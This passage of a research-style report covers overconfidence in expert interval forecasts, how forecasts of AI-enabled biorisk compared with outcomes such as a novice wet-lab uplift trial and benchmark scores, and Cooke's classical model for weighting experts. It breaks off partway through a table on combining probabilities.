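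This theory predicts that people will be better calibrated when they give a probability for a range that someone else has chosen, because a small sample understates how far a population spreads, but the share of the sample in a given range matches the population's share on average. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment, 34% of true values fell outside 98% intervals when students supplied the limits, but 5% did when the students gave probabilities for values that the experimenters had chosen. Murphy and Winkler's forecasters, however, were better calibrated when they chose the limits themselves, perhaps because they had thousands of days to draw on.

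Poor memory can't fully explain the misses either. In a 1973 study, 31 people estimated 14 quantities with the historical figures in front of them, such as eight years of consumer prices. Even so, 42% of the true values fell outside their 98% intervals. For 11 of the 14 questions, using the historical minimum and maximum as the interval would have produced no misses.

Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster suggested in 1995 that people give narrow intervals because they want to be informative. If someone asks when a guest will arrive, "between noon and midnight" is probably correct but not useful. Yaniv and Foster found that people often prefer a narrow interval that just misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. They modelled this preference with a penalty that adds the distance from the truth to the middle of the interval, divided by the interval's width, to a multiple of the logarithm of the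 width. For the two intervals in the interval-score example, with a true value of 30 and a multiple of one, the penalty is 1.5 + 2.3 = 3.8 for the interval from 10 to 20 and 0.25 + 3.7 = 3.9 for the interval from 0 to 40. The narrow interval is slightly better by this standard, although its interval score is nearly three times as bad.

The idea that people trade accuracy for usefulness fits a result from Alpert and Raiffa, whose students set much the same limits whether they were asked to leave a 2% or a 0.2% chance of the true value falling outside them. People who choose a width that sounds useful will pay little attention to the stated percentage. However, if they were making this trade knowingly, they should widen their intervals when accuracy is rewarded. In one study of students, neither course credit nor feedback from a scoring rule changed how many true values fell outside the limits,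 so the preference for informative answers is probably a habit that people don't notice.

Anchoring on the best guess is the most familiar explanation for overly narrow intervals, but it has the least support. Most experiments found no benefit from asking for the extremes first, and one from 1975 found that doing so made the intervals less accurate. In that experiment, 8% of true values fell outside students' 1% and 99% quantiles when they gave their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles first, compared with 16% when they started with the 1% and 99% quantiles.

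Weak arithmetic doesn't seem to be why people give intervals that are too narrow, at least among executives. Ben-David and colleagues asked executives how many years it would take $1 to grow to $1 million if it doubled every year. About half came within a year of the correct answer, 20, and those who were further off did not give narrower intervals. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested that people may have a reasonable feeling for how much they know but translate it badly into numbers. This would help explain why a little feedback helps quickly and further feedback adds less.

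### How much of the effect is an artefact?

Critics have argued that researchers create some of this overconfidence by the way they analyse answers and choose questions. In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that random error in people's answers can make them look overconfident even when they have no bias. Suppose each statement in a set is 70% likely to be true and an official feels exactly that confident about each one, but the official's answers vary randomly between 50% and 90%. A researcher who picks out the statements rated 90% will find that only 70% of them are true. Random error could explain much of the pattern in Friedman's data, but his figures don't show how much. Whatever the cause, most of his officials would have scored better by answering 50% to everything.

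Random error in the width of intervals also lowers their hit rate, because intervals that are too narrow lose more hits than intervals that are too wide by the same amount gain. For example, an expert's 80% intervals might have the right width on average, with half of them 50% too narrow and the other half 50% too wide. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the narrow intervals contain the truth 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, so the overall hit rate is 71%. This could explain a modest shortfall, but not the executives' 36%. Even if half of an expert's intervals had no width and the others were twice as wide as necessary, the hit rate would be 49%. The executives' intervals were also too narrow on average, at about a third of the historical width. Soll and Klayman, whose experiments on question formats also measured this effect, concluded that variation in width contributes to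 overconfidence but that the main cause is intervals that are systematically too narrow.

The choice of questions matters more. Quiz writers like surprising answers, and a set of surprising answers will make anyone look overconfident. In one experiment, people gave ranges that should have contained a third of the true values. The ranges contained 23% of the true values for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people, so the ranges for ages were too wide. Alpert and Raiffa's students did much better than they did overall on two questions about the preferences of their own group, such as whether they liked Scotch or bourbon. On those questions, 58% of the true values fell inside the 50% intervals and 17% fell outside the outer limits, which is still a lot of misses for limits meant to exclude almost nothing.

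Nobody selected stock market returns or physical constants to trick people, but a survey can still cover an unlucky period. The decade of the executives' forecasts included two market crashes. In the calm stretch from June 2003 to November 2006, their hit rate rose to 59%, which was about 21 percentage points short of 80% instead of 44. Roughly half the shortfall therefore remained in the conditions that suited them best. Some of that remainder came from pessimism, since nearly all the misses in that period were returns above the interval.

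The error that remains after these corrections is large enough to matter, but no single figure describes it. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* suggests widening people's first, narrow intervals by a standard amount. If 50% intervals contain the truth only a third of the time, and the errors are normal, they need to be about 1.5 times as wide. The same calculation gives a factor of 2.7 for the 98% intervals that missed 39% of the time in Alpert and Raiffa's experiment, so the factor that corrects 50% intervals would leave 98% intervals too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa thought that just telling people to widen their ranges was not good enough, because the size of the error varied so much between questions and between people.

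## How forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities have turned out

Estimates of the annual risk of an AI-assisted epidemic are almost impossible to check against events, but researchers can check forecasts of the steps that lead to one, such as when AI will match experts on a test or how much it will help beginners in a laboratory. The outcomes of only a few of these forecasts are known so far. Experts mostly expected AI to reach high test scores later than it did, and in the one large laboratory trial they expected it to help people more than it did.

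### A test score that came five years early

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute also asked how this risk would change if AI gained certain abilities. The median expert put it at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

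The median participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists until after 2030. When the institute compared AI models with virologists after the survey, it found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary of the survey, adds that AI had probably met another of the 13 conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

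Part of the error came from underestimating what AI could already do. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to beat the median expert virologist on the test was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked in the 75th percentile. Anyone who thought AI was still well below the typical virologist would naturally have expected it to take years to match the best team. Organisers can reduce this error by testing current models before the survey and showing the panel the results.

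The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now that AI has met the condition, because the experts' estimate may reflect much more than the test score. They had to suppose that AI reached this level by early 2026, years before most of them expected it, and many probably imagined a world in which AI was advancing faster in other ways too. They also seem to have treated the test as a close substitute for practical ability. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, slightly less than for a high score on a set of questions. The small difference may be noise, but the risk should be clearly higher if half of all non-experts can make the virus than if AI only scores well on the test.

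### A trial with 153 beginners

A laboratory trial soon tested how much AI models of that generation helped beginners in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (including o3) without the usual safety filters.

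The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The main measure was whether they completed three of these tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) completed all three, as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%).

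AI may still have helped. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell task, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks in the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. However, they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They had expected far more successes, and with so few, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

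### What the forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict the share of each group that would complete all three tasks. The panel consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median forecasts alongside the rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed when they planned the trial:

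| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. But Parry and colleagues warn that the groups are small, and none of their tests of the differences between groups was significant at the 5% level. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the order of the three groups stayed the same more than 75% of the time, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

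Chance could explain why the panel's forecast for the internet-only group missed. If each of the 76 people had a 12% chance of success, the probability that five or fewer would succeed is about 9%. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the miss on the AI group. If each of the 77 people had a 27% chance, the probability that four or fewer would succeed is about one in a million. Even with the superforecasters' 16%, it is about one in 280.

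Risk thresholds usually concern the absolute increase in risk, and the panel clearly overestimated AI's benefit in absolute terms. Its medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but a rough 95% confidence interval for the observed difference runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 7. The trial doesn't rule out the panel's relative estimate. The same medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the observed ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

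### How the result changed estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

This panel answered at least four months after o3 matched the top virologists, yet its median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier survey's. The panels and the wording differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, if this panel had believed that o3's score raised the risk fivefold, its median should have been higher. Either the forecasters didn't know about the result or they thought it mattered less than the earlier panel did.

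Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial results and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The drop is small, and its starting point is uncertain because the post gives the first median for all 77 forecasters as 0.3% in the text and 0.2% in a footnote. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

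The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions suggest that the trial should have changed their risk estimates more. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The median risk estimate was 0.7% if 5% of people succeeded without AI and 25% with it, 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded, and 0.3% if only 5% did. A forecaster who expected a 27% success rate in 2025 should therefore have started near 0.7%, then dropped to about 0.3% on learning the result. The medians of separate questions need not be exactly consistent, but these suggest that many forecasters hadn't connected how much they thought AI helps in practice to their overall estimate of risk.

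It also makes sense that the forecasters lowered their estimates of an outbreak much less than their estimates of beginners' ability to make a virus. An outbreak also requires someone who wants to cause one or has a serious accident, and a trial with paid volunteers provides no evidence about how common such people are.

### Forecasts of AI test scores

The virology test is not the only one on which experts were too slow. In 2022, the institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, including several about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that they gave to what actually happened:

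| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The domain experts did better than the superforecasters on these four questions, but worse at forecasting the laboratory trial. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. An organiser therefore can't assume that either group will be better on the next question about AI, which is a reason to recruit both.

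The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. As in the laboratory trial, the forecasters were too optimistic about work that has to succeed in the physical world.

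Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the result doesn't prove that continuing the trend is the best way to forecast AI. But an organiser can calculate the trend in a few minutes and ask any expert who departs from it to explain why.

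The Forecasting Research Institute's current expert panel has continued to forecast slow progress. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

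Progress that experts expected to take five years happened in a few weeks, but the test set was very small. A reader commented under the post that it had 15 problems, which means GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the four leading models had each solved only one, but between them they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast was still too low, though only by the equivalent of about three problems.

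The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 concern METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast, and the experts' median was only about 10% higher than it, with over seven months of the year left.

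### Did the intervals contain the results?

These publications report medians and group probabilities but not how often outcomes fell within the experts' intervals, so they don't show whether those intervals were wide enough to allow for the errors in the medians.

For the laboratory trial, forecasters gave quantiles on 12 questions whose answers are now known. Parry and colleagues scored the forecasts with a rule that rewards accurate and informative ones, then used the scores to pick the 15 best forecasters, 10 superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. From the same forecasts, they could also count how many 90% intervals contained the 5.2%, and anyone who wants to use such a panel to set a threshold should ask for that count.

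Some published ranges are easy to mistake for the experts' own uncertainty intervals. The biorisk survey's chart shows 95% confidence intervals for the group's median, which show how precisely the survey measured that median. Parry and colleagues report quartiles, which show how closely the forecasters agreed. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, with quartiles of 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, five successes is the only result in that range. Even if everyone's true chance of success were exactly 7%, that result would occur only 18% of the time.

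The 2022 tournament allows a rough check of the forecasters' 80% intervals. If the published figures are the probabilities each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, a figure below 10% means the result was above the group's 90% quantile and so outside its 80% interval. This happened on three of the four questions for the superforecasters and on one for the domain experts. The questions are not independent tests, because all four outcomes depended on how fast AI improved, but both groups' median forecasts were below the actual result on all four.

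### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

The organisers of a test define the problem, supply the facts and decide what counts as a correct answer. Developers can train and test models on thousands of similar problems, and progress can be fast. To help someone make a virus, a model's advice also has to work despite that person's clumsiness, vague questions and limited ability to recognise bad advice.

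Hong and colleagues found signs of all these problems. Models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a beginner had little chance of noticing the errors. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI lowered their opinion of how much it had helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

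The computer-based trial in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) supports this explanation. Access to AI models raised beginners' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure, "4.16×" more accurate, is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. AI made no clear difference on long-form virology questions, where average scores were 0.53 with it and 0.58 without, so even in computer-based work, people can't always make use of a model's ability.

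Forecasters may also have misjudged which parts of the laboratory work were hard. Hong and colleagues expected the cell task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 95 of the 153 participants completed it. Only nine of those 95 also completed the other two tasks. If AI helps most with a step many people can do without it, it adds little to their chance of completing all the steps.

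Some of the overestimate may have little to do with AI. *Forecasting Social Science* analyzed 100 forecasting projects, 66 of which had results, and found that people on average overestimate how much a treatment will change an outcome. The average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well, so a panel may be better at ranking treatments than at estimating the size of their effects.

The trial tested beginners over eight weeks with models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. A trained biologist can recognise bad advice, and a determined group could spend longer than eight weeks. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Models have improved considerably since mid-2025, but no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

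### What this means for thresholds based on test scores

Suppose a regulator will accept an increase in annual risk of at most 0.5 percentage points and uses the 2025 survey to set its capability threshold. The survey's median risk estimate rises by 1.2 points, from 0.3% to 1.5%, if an AI matches the top virology team, so o3, which matched the team, is over the limit. The panel that forecast the laboratory trial put the risk at 0.7%, an increase of 0.4 points, even if a quarter of beginners succeeded with AI. About 5% actually succeeded, so by this panel's estimates o3 is well under the limit. The disagreement comes almost entirely from how much practical help a high test score is assumed to imply.

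Tying the threshold to measured uplift, as *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does, avoids much of this guesswork. In the paper's model, if AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also produces significant results in a study of attack planning, the annual probability that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. That estimate still depends heavily on judgement, and its author considers it highly uncertain, but the experts no longer have to guess what a test score implies about a beginner's ability in the laboratory.

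Uplift trials are slow, though. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A developer that waits for a trial before acting may be basing its safeguards on an outdated model. Test scores are available much sooner, so they are better for deciding when to start a trial and prepare safeguards. The trial's results can then determine how strict the safeguards should be.

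Experts expect high scores too late, which could leave governments too little time to prepare. In the 2025 survey, the median expert thought that if half of non-experts could make influenza, two measures together could reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Developers would keep their leading models closed and protect them against users who try to get round the safeguards, and the law would require companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. Such a law can take years to pass and enforce. A government that believed the median forecast would have thought it had until after 2030, but the test result was only months away.

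## Testing experts on known answers and combining them

Some forecasters of the laboratory trial did much better than the rest, but nobody knew in advance who they would be. Organisers can look for such people with seed questions, to which only the organisers know the answers. The best-known way of using the results is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. It scores each expert on the seed questions and weights their answers to the real questions accordingly.

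### From seed questions to weights

Seed questions should resemble the real ones. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator asked experts about past changes in food prices, then about future ones. The experts gave quantiles for both. Studies of this kind usually use the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

Three quantiles divide the scale into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values if the expert is calibrated. The organisers count how many true values fell in each bin and measure how far the counts are from these shares:

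T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that fell in a bin, and p is the share expected there. The sum covers all four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, Cooke (2016) takes this probability from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

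Suppose that, out of ten true values, two fall below an expert's 5% quantile, three on each side of the median but inside the interval, and two above the 95% quantile. Then:

T = 20 × (0.4 × ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.6 × ln(0.30/0.45)) ≈ 6.2

The corresponding score is about 0.10. Other results give these scores:

| Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Hit rate | Calibration score |
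|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 60% | 0.008 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 0.002 |

Two of these experts have a hit rate of 60%, but the one whose misses are all on the same side scores far lower, because the score also falls when answers are consistently too low or too high. The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because the ideal result would put half a true value in each outer bin, which is impossible.

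An expert could score 0.55 by giving very wide intervals. The model therefore adds an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with a flat distribution over the range of the panel's answers. For each question, this score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four bins, where r is the bin's share of that range. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 10, 30 and 60 score 0.41, and quantiles of 25, 30 and 40 score 1.46. The organisers average these scores over the questions.

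An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, and is zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.05 and there are three experts:

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 60% |
| Ben | 0.10 | 1.46 | 0.15 | 40% |
| Carla | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 0% |

To choose the cutoff, the organisers try each possible value, combine the experts who remain, and score the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. They then keep the cutoff that gives the highest product. This often leaves only one expert with any weight.

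Cooke notes that calibration dominates the weights, because calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands and information scores only by small factors. But among experts who pass the cutoff, narrow intervals can make up for mediocre calibration. For example, Ben gets 40% of the weight even though his 90% intervals missed four out of ten true values.

### What ten questions can detect

Many studies use about ten seed questions. If an expert's misses are equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of scoring below 0.05 with ten questions is:

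| True hit rate of the expert's 90% intervals | Chance of a score below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 50% | 75% |

So ten questions will probably expose an expert whose intervals miss half the time, but probably not one whose intervals miss three times in ten. They are even less useful for ranking experts who pass. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes two imaginary experts who give identical answers except for four medians. One gets those four medians exactly right and scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. The first expert scores lower because the model counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the bin below it. Hanea and Nane rightly conclude that such a difference means little, but the model would still give the higher-scoring expert about twice the weight of the other.

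Asking more seed questions makes the scores more precise. If an expert answered 20 questions with results in the same proportions as in the worked example, the score would fall from 0.10 to 0.006. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions when a panel has up to 35 real questions and at least a day to answer them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) points out that organisers have to weigh the extra precision against the experts' time.

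The extra questions help much less if their answers depend on the same thing. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated calibrated experts answering questions with a common cause, such as the same economic indicator in several regions. If the common cause behaves unexpectedly, all the true values shift the same way and a calibrated expert looks poorly calibrated. In the simulations, 2.9% of calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on ten independent questions, compared with 14.3% on ten strongly dependent questions and 68.4% on 100 strongly dependent questions. In three real social science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though conclusions about individual experts depended on how he modelled the dependence.

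### Performance weights against equal weights

The obvious alternative is to weight all experts equally. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two approaches in 33 professional studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test the result. Reusing the questions favours performance weights, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

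Performance weights won these comparisons because they produced narrower distributions. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions in the 49 studies was 0.43, lower than the 0.54 for equal weights. But the test multiplies calibration by information, and Colson and Cooke found that performance weights roughly doubled the information. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that judging the method by the same formula that sets its weights may favour it. Holding out questions does not answer this objection. The choice of formula matters for risk thresholds because a regulator who worries about the upper end of the range may prefer a wide distribution to a narrow one that is slightly less well calibrated.

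Other researchers have found weaker evidence for performance weights. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen found that these weights did better in nine of 14 earlier studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies, but not when they expanded it to 40. These researchers removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the remaining questions and tested the panel on the one they had removed.

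Cooke has shown that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another thinks 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads. The two experts fit the record equally well and deserve equal weight. If we remove one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the expert who expects heads by four to one, and the weighted panel gives the missing tail a 32% chance instead of the 50% it would get with equal weights. A removed head would also get 32%, so performance weights seem to make the prediction worse whichever toss we remove.

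Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are only luck. They randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were only luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. But the real panels' average calibration score was higher than the shuffled panels' median in 42 of the 49 studies, so the experts do differ in skill. This does not refute equal weighting, although Cooke and colleagues think it does, because organisers have to identify the better experts from a handful of answers. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were held out.

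Performance weights help most when the panel has at least one excellent member. Where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the performance-weighted panel's combined score on held-out questions was typically 2.1 times that of the equally weighted panel, compared with 1.2 times otherwise. Only 133 of the 516 experts in the 49 studies scored above even 0.05, so organisers can't count on finding an excellent one. For a small panel on AI risk, it seems sensible to use equal weights, exclude only experts with extremely low scores, and publish the performance-weighted result as well.

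### Seed questions for AI risk

Nobody can write a seed question whose answer is the annual probability of an AI-assisted epidemic. Organisers can only test experts on related quantities that somebody will measure or has measured. Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close they are to the subject and by whether the answer exists yet. For a panel on AI-assisted cyberattacks, the possibilities might include:

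| | Answer will appear soon after the session | Answer exists but is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Most desirable: a new model's score on a hacking test next month | Reasonable: success rates in a developer's unpublished uplift trial |
| Neighbouring subject | Reasonable: the number of ransomware attacks in the next official report | Last resort: the share of staff fooled in a past security exercise |

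Unusually many questions about AI resolve quickly. For example, METR published a new time horizon less than three weeks after the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its panel to predict one. Experts also can't look up the answers to questions about the future. If the answers already exist, Hanea and Nane advise having a facilitator present, at least by video, while the experts work.

However, most questions about AI models' abilities depend on how fast AI is improving. If models improve faster than expected, that one surprise could make an expert miss ten test scores out of ten. Calleo points out that a single set of answers can't fully separate a shared surprise from an expert's own bias. He also calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones. Organisers should therefore mix questions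 about AI with others about attackers, defences and laboratory work. This would also test whether an expert is good at only one part of the problem. The virologists' poor forecasts of beginners' success suggest that this can happen.

Success on seed questions may not carry over to the real questions. Hanea and Nane argue that both should have the same format, and cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. An expert who gives good intervals for test scores between 20% and 80% may also be unable to tell an annual risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. Seed questions about rare but recorded events, such as the share of companies that suffer a certain kind of attack in a year, would be closer to the real questions. A poor score is therefore more useful than a good one, because there is little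 reason to trust an expert's interval for an epidemic if their intervals fail on next month's test results, but a good score doesn't show that they can estimate the risk of an event that has never happened.

### Training, feedback and widening

The classical model changes how much each expert counts but does not change their intervals. Organisers can also try to improve the intervals by training the experts or by adjusting their answers afterwards.

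Organisers usually train experts by explaining quantiles and giving them practice questions with feedback. Some use questions on another subject, such as the weather, so that the experts concentrate on expressing uncertainty. Hanea and Nane recommend practice but present no test of how much it helps. Alpert and Raiffa's feedback to their students cut the misses by roughly half but still left far too many.

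Cooke doesn't want experts to learn during the test, because someone who widens their intervals after several misses is no longer giving independent answers. If organisers show experts their seed results before the real questions, the scores measure how the experts answered before the feedback. It is better to give feedback on practice questions and then score the experts on separate seed questions.

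Widening intervals by a formula takes no effort from the experts, but ten questions give little idea of how far to widen them. Suppose six of an expert's ten 90% intervals contain the true value. If errors are normally distributed and the expert's intervals contain the true value 60% of the time in the long run, they need to be 1.95 times as wide. But the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 26% to 88%, so the right factor could be anything from 1.06 to 4.9. Using the whole panel's answers to estimate a common factor helps less than the number of answers suggests, because everyone faced the same questions and probably made some of the same mistakes. Widening also leaves the median unchanged, so it doesn't correct an expert whose estimates are consistently too low.

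Organisers can adjust single probabilities in a similar way. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2004) moves an overconfident expert's answer part of the way back to a baseline, on a scale of log odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the event happens and the probability that it doesn't). If the baseline is 1%, the expert says 20% and the organisers go halfway, the adjusted answer is 4.8%. This may be reasonable for an expert with a long record of exaggeration. Without such a record, going halfway is a guess, and in this example it cuts an alarming estimate to less than a quarter of its original value.

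### Combining two experts who disagree

Suppose one expert's 90% interval for the chance that an attack succeeds is 1% to 5%, and another's is 20% to 40%. A simple way to combine them is averaging quantiles, which here means averaging the two lower ends and the two upper ends. The result is 10.5% to 22.5%. Most of that interval lies between 5% and 20%, a range both experts think improbable, and the interval is narrower than the gap between their medians.

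Averaging probabilities instead asks how likely each expert thinks every possible value is, and averages those answers. For example, one expert puts 95% on values below 5% and the other puts almost nothing there, so the combined distribution puts about 48% there. The combined 90% interval covers both views, from roughly 1% to 40%. If both experts' beliefs are lognormal, it runs from 1.2% to 37%:

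| | 90% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who gives low figures | 1% to 5% | 2.2% |
| Expert who gives high figures | 20% to 40% | 28% |
| Average of their quantiles | 10.5% to 22.5% | 15% |
| Average of their probabilities | 1.2% to 37% | 13% |

Neither expert thinks 13%, the median of the combined distribution, is a likely value. The distribution puts only 5% probability on the range from 5% to 20%, so anyone who reports only the median is reporting an unlikely value that falls between the two experts' estimates.

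Kenneth Lichtendahl, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Robert Winkler suggested in 2013 that averaging experts' quantiles might work better than averaging their probabilities. Averaging probabilities does make the combined interval wider than necessary if every expert is calibrated and their medians differ only slightly. But most experts' intervals are too narrow, so some extra width helps. Of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, averaging quantiles gave a calibration score below 0.05 in 18, while averaging probabilities with equal weights did so in only one, according to their published scores.

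### Combining single probabilities

Sometimes organisers have only one number from each expert. Suppose five experts put the annual probability of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The mean is 2.3% and the median is 0.3%. Another option is the geometric mean of odds. The organisers divide each probability by the probability that the event won't happen, multiply the five results together, take the fifth root and convert it back to a probability. Changing one expert's answer shows how differently the rules behave:

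| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer rises from 10% to 50% | Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
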